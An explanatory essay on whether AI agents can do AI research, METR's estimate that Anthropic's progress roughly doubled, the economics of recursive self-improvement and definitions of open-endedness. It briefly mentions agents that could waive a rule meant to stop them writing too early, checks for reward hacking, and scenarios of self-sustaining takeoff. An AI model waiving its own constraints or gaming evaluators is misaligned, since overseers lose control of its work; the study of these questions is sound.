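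Small experiments are a poor way to reject an idea. If a small experiment detects a good idea only 30% of the time, an agent that tries three good ideas once each has a 34% chance of rejecting all of them. With larger experiments that detect a good idea 90% of the time, the chance is 0.1%. The agents also started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so the first ideas they rejected were the ones most worth testing properly.

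After seeing agents commit too early in trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent, a helper that the main agent can call on, judged that they had explored enough. This didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the system could waive the rule itself.

The agents judged individual results more carefully than the project as a whole. A test on a second model seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the records. Both agents dropped their initial, more attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

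Each agent could also send its paper to a subagent that saw only the finished document and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that a few failed signals didn't show that no useful signal existed. Much the same objection to the agent's six hand-designed statistics appeared in its final self-review, but the agent kept its approach and added caveats.

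Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI is better at recognising good research than at producing it, and that reinforcement learning might be able to exploit this gap. However, the AI reviewer saw only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Including good papers written by people would show whether the AI reviewer can tell good research from bad.

By the first deadline, both agents had submitted papers that they rated below the standard for acceptance, along with lists of what they would do next. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another day. The Personas agent spent nine hours of it testing a new method, which failed. The TabPFN agent stopped with two hours left, though its own reviewer had given its paper another weak rejection.

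### What two papers can show

To check whether the scaffold had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI makes for its own models. The time and model budgets were the same. Nearly all the failures recurred, so they probably aren't specific to one model or scaffold.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. This probably didn't decide the outcome, because the main faults were plain and the AI reviewer found many of them too, but it could matter in a closer case.

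The tested models also date from the middle of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly improving at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

The bigger uncertainty is how much these failures matter for AI development. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known measure. If most progress comes from making training faster and raising scores on known tasks, agents could contribute a lot without being able to write a good paper. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, the same agents would mostly speed up the work between those ideas.

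The experiment also didn't test whether agents can choose a good question, because people supplied both questions. Choosing questions is especially hard to automate with the methods described so far. A training run can score thousands of answers in a day, but finding out whether a question was worth asking may take months of work.

People still choose the questions, but this doesn't show that agents can't. A direct test would have agents and experienced researchers each propose questions, then give every question to the same research team with the same budget. Reviewers could judge the results without knowing who proposed each question. If the researchers' questions led to better papers, the difference would measure how much better they choose questions, separately from their skill at carrying out research.

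### Anthropic's faster progress

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

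METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes METR's assessment at length, reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at the old rate.

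An index that combines several benchmarks can keep rising after models reach the top of any one of them, but its units come from a statistical model. Saying that progress is "twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point on the index represents about as much progress near the top of the scale as it does lower down. If a point near the top represents less progress, some of the measured acceleration isn't real.

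The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The latter figure may be lower because Anthropic was partly catching up. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look faster. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

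The index mostly covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, which can exaggerate how useful a model is. In another study, METR found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, for example because automating more research tasks might speed up progress further.

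METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding to METR's assessment, summarised it as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

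METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computation or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is weaker than having evidence that no such limits exist. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers speed up. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, and METR's team had some disagreement, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The rise in the index is therefore better supported than the 80% figure, which depends more on METR's judgement. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in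 the coming weeks".

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The average was about half that a few months earlier, with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

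Some of the difference could be real. If AI makes 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the company works only about twice as fast overall. The remaining 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

People are also bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial by METR (2026), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, since the study missed some of the developers and tasks for which AI helps most. It also warns that the very high speed-ups some developers report can be unreliable.

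Code output is a more objective measure, but estimating research progress from it requires further assumptions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate is far below eight because the value of someone's work doesn't grow in proportion to the code they produce.

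Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude could be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. The extrapolation assumes that later tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the early ones, but a company would probably hand over the easiest work first.

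In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set OpenAI's research priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security (2026) reports that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene.

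OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models doesn't mention this contribution. The claim may be true, but to judge it, outsiders would need to know what Sol did and how much of its work people had to correct.

Outside review can also find that a company has understated its progress. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models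 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with too few people, coarse questions and a framing that could have influenced the answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

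### How loops can level off while progress speeds up

AI development can accelerate even if every loop inside it levels off, because people can start a new loop when the old one stops producing large gains. Suppose each round of a loop takes a week, and the gains start at 10 points and halve each round. After four rounds, the loop has gained 18.75 of a possible 20 points. People spend a fifth week choosing a new target and building a test for it, then start another loop with the same limit. Over each five-week cycle, the company gains an average of 3.75 points a week.

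Now suppose AI halves the time each round takes. The four rounds take two weeks and the human work still takes one, so the company gains 6.25 points a week, about 1.7 times as many as before. Each loop still levels off in the same way. Even if the rounds took no time, the company could gain at most 18.75 points a week, five times its original pace, unless the human work also became faster.

Companies can change almost everything that the closed experiments held fixed. When a model has mastered a benchmark, people can write a harder one. They can also train a new model to replace the one inside an agent, collect new data when training makes a model's answers too similar to one another, or fix an evaluator that the agent has learned to exploit. AI can help with all of this without running the whole process.

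The example assumes that each new target offers as much improvement as the last. If good targets become harder to find, progress could slow even as the rounds get faster. METR's assessment covers one year at one company, so it can't show which effect will be stronger in the long run.

To replace people in this process, an agent would have to recognise when a line of research has little left to offer and find a better one. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested faced this decision on a smaller scale. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach in the remaining days.

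## When would AI-driven AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI can speed up research, but research also tends to get harder as the easier improvements run out. Acceleration sustains itself only if the speedup from AI outpaces this growing difficulty without any growth in staff or hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research was at most a little over half as strong as this requires, though apparently strengthening. The estimate is very rough, and some of the published figures would reverse the conclusion that the feedback was too weak.

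### How long the next doubling takes

The simplest model has a single parameter. Let A be the performance of AI software and X all the research done so far. In suitable units,

A = X^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research doubles once. To double performance, X has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

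Now suppose AI does all the research, and software that performs twice as well does twice as much research per day on the same hardware. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, a doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but the AI works twice as fast, so it takes only 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

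| r | Each doubling takes | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 9.9 years | 53 years | 1,100 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 4.0 years | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |

At r = 1.2, any number of doublings would take less than 9.2 years in total. The equation therefore predicts infinite performance by then. That is impossible, so r would have to fall or something else would have to stop the process first.

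At r = 0.7, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but performance has no ceiling. Performance eventually grows roughly as time to the power 2.3, so running the process ten times as long multiplies performance by about 200. Performance levels off only if it reaches a physical or logical limit, or if an input is missing. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

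### Estimating r from the past

Nobody has observed AI doing all the research, so economists estimate r from human research. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, and found that steady progress required more and more research. This leaves open whether r is above 1, because even at r = 1.2 each doubling needs 78% more research than the last. But it makes progress unlikely to speed up with a fixed number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) reached the same conclusion about software and AI algorithms. Acceleration in those fields would need another source of feedback, such as better AI doing more of the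 research.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, measured by the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. For pretraining, Ho and colleagues estimate a threefold efficiency gain per year, while Gundlach and colleagues find 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold and Ho, in later work, tenfold. Research effort has roughly tripled each year, judging by staff numbers at the leading companies and the supply of chips. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort gives very different values of r, depending on which efficiency estimate is used.

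| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 times as long |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 times as long |
| Pretraining, Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.00 | as long |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 times as long |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.10 | 0.70 times as long |

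These figures are consistent with anything from a sharp slowdown to rapid acceleration. The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would mean an r of about 1.6.

Algorithmic progress is hard to observe. Researchers usually calculate it as the improvement that extra computation can't explain, so any error in the computation figures becomes an error in the estimate. Those figures are especially uncertain for models released since 2024. Staff counts also include people who do no research.

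A harder problem is that some algorithms may help only large models, and training computation was growing four- to fivefold a year during all this progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. Better algorithms would then do nothing without more hardware, and a loop that improved only its software would reach a true plateau.

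### Researchers without computers

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

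How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Research effort, R, is a kind of average of researchers and computation for experiments. When σ is low, the scarcer input largely determines the result. A standard formula is

R = (a·N^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

N is the number of researchers, human and AI, E is the computation available for experiments, and a is the weight on researchers. When σ is 1, the formula becomes N^a × E^(1 − a). The table shows how many times research effort increases when both inputs have equal weight and the hardware is fixed.

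| σ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI researchers would only double research effort. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down as research got harder, but it wouldn't stop, because the experiments would continue.

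Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from changes in relative prices. If computation becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 5% more of it per researcher, σ is about 0.5. If they use 20% more, σ is about 2. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

One reason is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so better software partly makes up for a shortage of chips. That helps little if researchers can judge an idea only by trying it on a model as large as their next one. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that algorithms improved faster at large scale is some evidence that larger models do require larger experiments.

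### From a better model to more research

The simplest model assumes that software that performs twice as well does twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with something measurable. In their main feedback path, better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms. They describe each response with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

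(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume r is 1, so each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the company's research effort, an increase of about 15% per point with continuous compounding.

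They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If research effort really quadrupled over those 16 points, it grew 9% per point.

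That is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated, and making people more productive raises research effort by a smaller proportion, because research also needs computers. The survey also accompanied Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points come from a different model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not making clear what it asked or how long people spent answering. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point.

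The loop could also be closer to sustaining itself than the comparison suggests, because an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. If effort rose 1.5-fold over the first eight points and 2.7-fold over the next eight, the gain per point would have gone from 5% to 12%. The threshold also depends on r. With the tenfold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which a gain of 9% would already exceed, but it rises to 42% with the 1.5-fold estimate.

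Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right, and the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether the loop has crossed the threshold.

### Money, data and uneven progress

Feedback also runs through the economy. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues show that these effects add to the software loop. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops add 0.5, the total is 1.1, and acceleration sustains itself, though neither would be enough alone.

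The economic loops are slower, and people can interrupt them. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Spending on AI also can't grow faster than the economy forever.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computation falls by just under half, and further progress depends on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect larger gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, than in designing new architectures.

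AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. The software loop could then accelerate while its economic effects lagged. The gains might spread later, for example if a system discovered an algorithm that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

### Friction

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up its own development but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. He argues that friction grows as companies add more agents and computation.

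One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single metric, while a leading model has to do many things well. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the training that follows pretraining, lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without harming the model's other abilities. He compares the present excitement to earlier hopes for AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, and says AutoML never changed his job.

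Copies of one model also tend to suggest similar ideas, and someone has to direct them. A researcher can get a lot from three or four agents, but Lambert thinks few people could use 30 or 40 well, and fewer still could come up with 300 tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be ten times as fast.

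The limit rises to 100 times if AI does 99% of the work, so Lambert's argument depends on the human share staying large. A better model might take over the work of directing other agents. Duplication of ideas looks harder to fix, since training often makes a model's answers less varied.

Lambert's last source of friction is politics inside companies. People decide which projects get expensive hardware, and he doubts they would give billions of dollars' worth to an isolated AI system. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeoff without human involvement, but a weaker reason to doubt acceleration, because managers who see good results can approve more spending.

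### A loop five to ten times too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, ranging from AI that makes researchers more productive to a runaway loop, which he thinks would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He still expects AI to progress very fast compared with most technologies.

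Naam's figure is much more pessimistic than the 9% and 15% above, which imply the loop needs to become only about 1.7 times stronger. If he measures strength the same way, his range corresponds to a gain of 1.5% to 3% per index point. Over 16 points, that would multiply research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Much of the disagreement would then be about how accurate the staff's report is.

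Naam's most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they typically reached an 80% success rate on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. On METR's coding tasks, Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks about three hours long.

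Without checks and retries, an agent that succeeds at 86% of such tasks would complete 32 in a row, about a day's work, less than 1% of the time.

The flat trend is harder to interpret because researchers may give models harder tasks of the same length as the models improve, which would keep the success rate level. Naam acknowledges that the OpenAI and METR tasks aren't directly comparable.

He also points out that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the research tasks in Anthropic's data but completed none autonomously. This is good evidence that research isn't close to full automation. It is weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is, because an assistant can make research much faster without finishing a project alone.

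### The case for continued acceleration

The main counterargument is that the weakest part of the loop is improving. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop that was, on average, too weak to sustain acceleration over the past two years could therefore become strong enough within a few more model generations.

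There is some evidence that this includes research judgement, which Lambert expects to remain a bottleneck. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made better decisions about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Further evidence comes from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that it finds the agents increasingly valuable.

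METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled made this case considerably stronger. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which could be a single advance rather than feedback. Around the release of Mythos, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said it was too early to tell, partly because an unusually large increase in training computation might explain Mythos's performance. METR later ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

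The result also surprised some experts. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Unreleased models account for part of the difference. Anthropic's estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models.

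METR also saw no strong diminishing returns and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, so one fast year fits his view, but several more years of acceleration would be much harder to reconcile with it.

The doubling doesn't show that acceleration had become self-sustaining, because training computation was still growing. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks the difference may be because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

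A doubled pace can also fade. Suppose again that r = 1, and that all other research inputs keep tripling every year. If AI doubles research effort once and then adds nothing more, algorithms at first improve twice as fast as before. After a year they improve only 20% faster than before, and after two years only 6% faster, because the extra research has used up the easier improvements sooner. AI's contribution has to keep growing for the pace to stay doubled, so we would learn much more from another two years of measurements like METR's than from the first.

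### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree most about how much research effort rises when models improve. The best way to measure this is to randomly assign researchers different models and compare their progress. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 did this for one task and found a speed-up of 1.8 times. An equal rise in total research effort would meet the 15% threshold only if the two models were less than about four index points apart. But faster work on one training script doesn't raise all research effort equally, so the experiment would need to cover a wider range of tasks.

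To estimate r, outsiders need to know how much computation has been used to train models since 2024 and how research spending is divided among staff, experiments, data and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. Companies could publish the growth rate of their training computation and the share of spending in each category without revealing which algorithms they use.

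To measure σ, companies could randomly assign teams different numbers of researchers and different amounts of computation. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both. But doubling may be too small a change to reveal σ. In the earlier table, twice the researchers raise effort by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 46% when it is 2, and managers could easily miss that difference when guessing. With 100 times the researchers, effort rises twofold when σ is 0.5 and thirtyfold when it is 2, so experiments with large numbers of AI agents and fixed hardware would be a much better test.

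## What counts as open-ended, and has any artificial system been open-ended?

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new and worth building on, with no fixed end point. Life on Earth has done this for billions of years, but nobody has shown that an artificial system can do it indefinitely. A simulated world called Geb passed the best-known test of open-endedness in 2001, though researchers doubt that the test measures the right thing. The language-model systems that come closest have run for about 200 rounds, and people set their tasks or targets in advance.

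### New, but not random

*Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) defines open-endedness as the continual production of novelty. Taken literally, this definition includes a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, because every number it prints is new. Few people would call that program inventive, so the definition needs care.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, exclude such cases by asking how well an observer can predict what comes next. The system produces a series of works, such as designs, proofs or game strategies, and the observer learns from each one. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting work T after seeing the first t works. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

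Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

In an open-ended system, an observer who stops learning will always meet a more surprising work later on, while an observer who keeps learning gets better at predicting each future work. The simplest example is a prediction error of T − t, where T is the work's place in the sequence and t is the number of works the observer has learned from.

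| Works seen so far | Error on work 4 | Error on work 5 | Error on work 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow along each row (novelty) and shrink down each column (learnability). An observer of the counting program soon works out the rule, after which every error is zero.

Random noise isn't open-ended either. Someone watching static on a television can learn that every dot is equally likely to be black or white. After that, no future picture is harder to predict than any other, so there is no more novelty. If the television keeps switching to unrelated random patterns, each switch may be a surprise, but the earlier patterns don't help to predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

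A solved game is not open-ended to an observer who knows the solution, because the observer has nothing left to learn. Suppose an observer knows the perfect strategy for Go and predicts how often each new version of AlphaZero would beat that strategy. No version would surprise the observer, however much it had improved on the last.

The novelty condition is weaker than it looks, because it allows the errors to grow by less and less. If an observer's errors on successive works were 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, each work would be more surprising than the one before, but the error would never reach 1. A system could therefore count as open-ended while its novelty levelled off. The learnability condition is much stricter, since every extra work has to improve every later prediction. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows a small chance that an extra work makes a prediction worse.

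### Open-ended for whom?

Under this definition, the same program can be open-ended for one person and not for another. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, as open-ended for expert players. It kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones, and experts improved by studying it. An average player would eventually find AlphaGo's moves too strange to learn from.

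The observer must also decide in advance which prediction errors count. A student reading a laboratory's papers, for example, would try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness becomes measurable once the observer is fixed. That seems right, but two people who agree on everything that happened in a run could still disagree about whether it was open-ended if they chose different observers.

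Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long it runs. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its gains in ability began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks weren't varied enough and its network was too small. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended over a time horizon of about one month. They expect POET, which invents obstacle courses for simulated walkers, to plateau once its agents can cross every terrain it can generate.

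They also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended to anyone who can model that data. It can still seem endless to a person, who would forget earlier material before reaching the end.

People also use the term more loosely. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts nearly the same formal definition, but for brevity it also applies "open-ended AI" to language models with added memory and to self-evolving agents, which it places between static models and fully open-ended ones.

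### Stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman emphasise what each discovery makes possible next. Their 2015 argument, as Hughes and colleagues summarise it, is that the stepping stones towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it. A search that rewards only resemblance to the goal will discard them.

Suppose a robot has to leave a maze, and the exit is just behind the wall in front of it. The only route starts by leading away from the exit. If the robot earns more reward the closer it gets to the exit, it will move up to the wall and stay there. The objective is deceptive because pursuing it prevents the robot from achieving it. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards the robot for reaching places it hasn't been before, however far they are from the exit, and the robot eventually reaches the exit as one of those places.

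The low-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent offer some support for this argument.

But a maze has few places to visit. A design with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million versions, and a search for novelty could try them all. With 200 choices there are about 10⁶⁰ versions, and the search could keep finding new ones without ever finding a useful one. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system might end up pursuing obscure theorems. Bailey and colleagues' self-play system had a similar problem without its target theorems. The stepping-stone argument therefore supports keeping low-scoring versions more than it supports giving up objectives altogether.

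### Measuring evolution

Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds simulated evolving systems, wanted a test that didn't depend on anyone's sense of surprise. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard began with the idea that useful innovations tend to last. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to every component of a system, such as each genotype (a particular set of genes). The counter rises by one for every time step the component survives. They then calculate three statistics:

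- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all the counters divided by the diversity.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that have only just become high enough to suggest a useful component, again divided by the diversity.

If three genotypes have survived for 2, 5 and 11 steps, the diversity is 3 and the mean activity is 6. If survival for 4 to 6 steps is the first sign that a genotype is useful, only the second genotype falls in that range, so the new activity is 5/3, or about 1.7.

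| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2. Bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3. Unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

A genotype can also survive by luck. To correct for this, Bedau and colleagues run a neutral shadow, a second population with the same mutation rate as the real one and with births and deaths at the same moments. In the shadow, chance determines which members reproduce and which die, so none of its activity can come from adaptation. They then subtract the shadow's activity from the real population's. For the counting program the difference would be zero, because its numbers never die and its shadow would therefore have the same activity.

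They applied the test to Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. They varied the mutation rate, how often agents interacted and how heavily the simulation taxed the agents' resources. Diversity stayed bounded every time, so Echo never got beyond class 2. The fossil record reached class 3 in two data sets, one of 7,111 families of organisms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals.

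The comparison wasn't quite even. The fossil record has no shadow, because Bedau and colleagues took a family's mere presence in it as evidence of adaptation. They also acknowledge that diversity can appear to grow because fewer old fossils than recent ones are available to study.

They also raise the objection that researchers have to choose the components before they start counting, so the test can't directly detect a new kind of component. They reply that a major change would still leave traces. For instance, the origin of many-celled life would show up as a burst of new cell types. Other critics dispute the basic assumption that a gene is beneficial if natural selection hasn't removed it.

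"Unbounded" also has an unusually demanding meaning here. A statistic counts as unbounded only if dividing it by the number of steps gives a result that doesn't shrink to zero over time. Diversity that grew as the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would have no ceiling.

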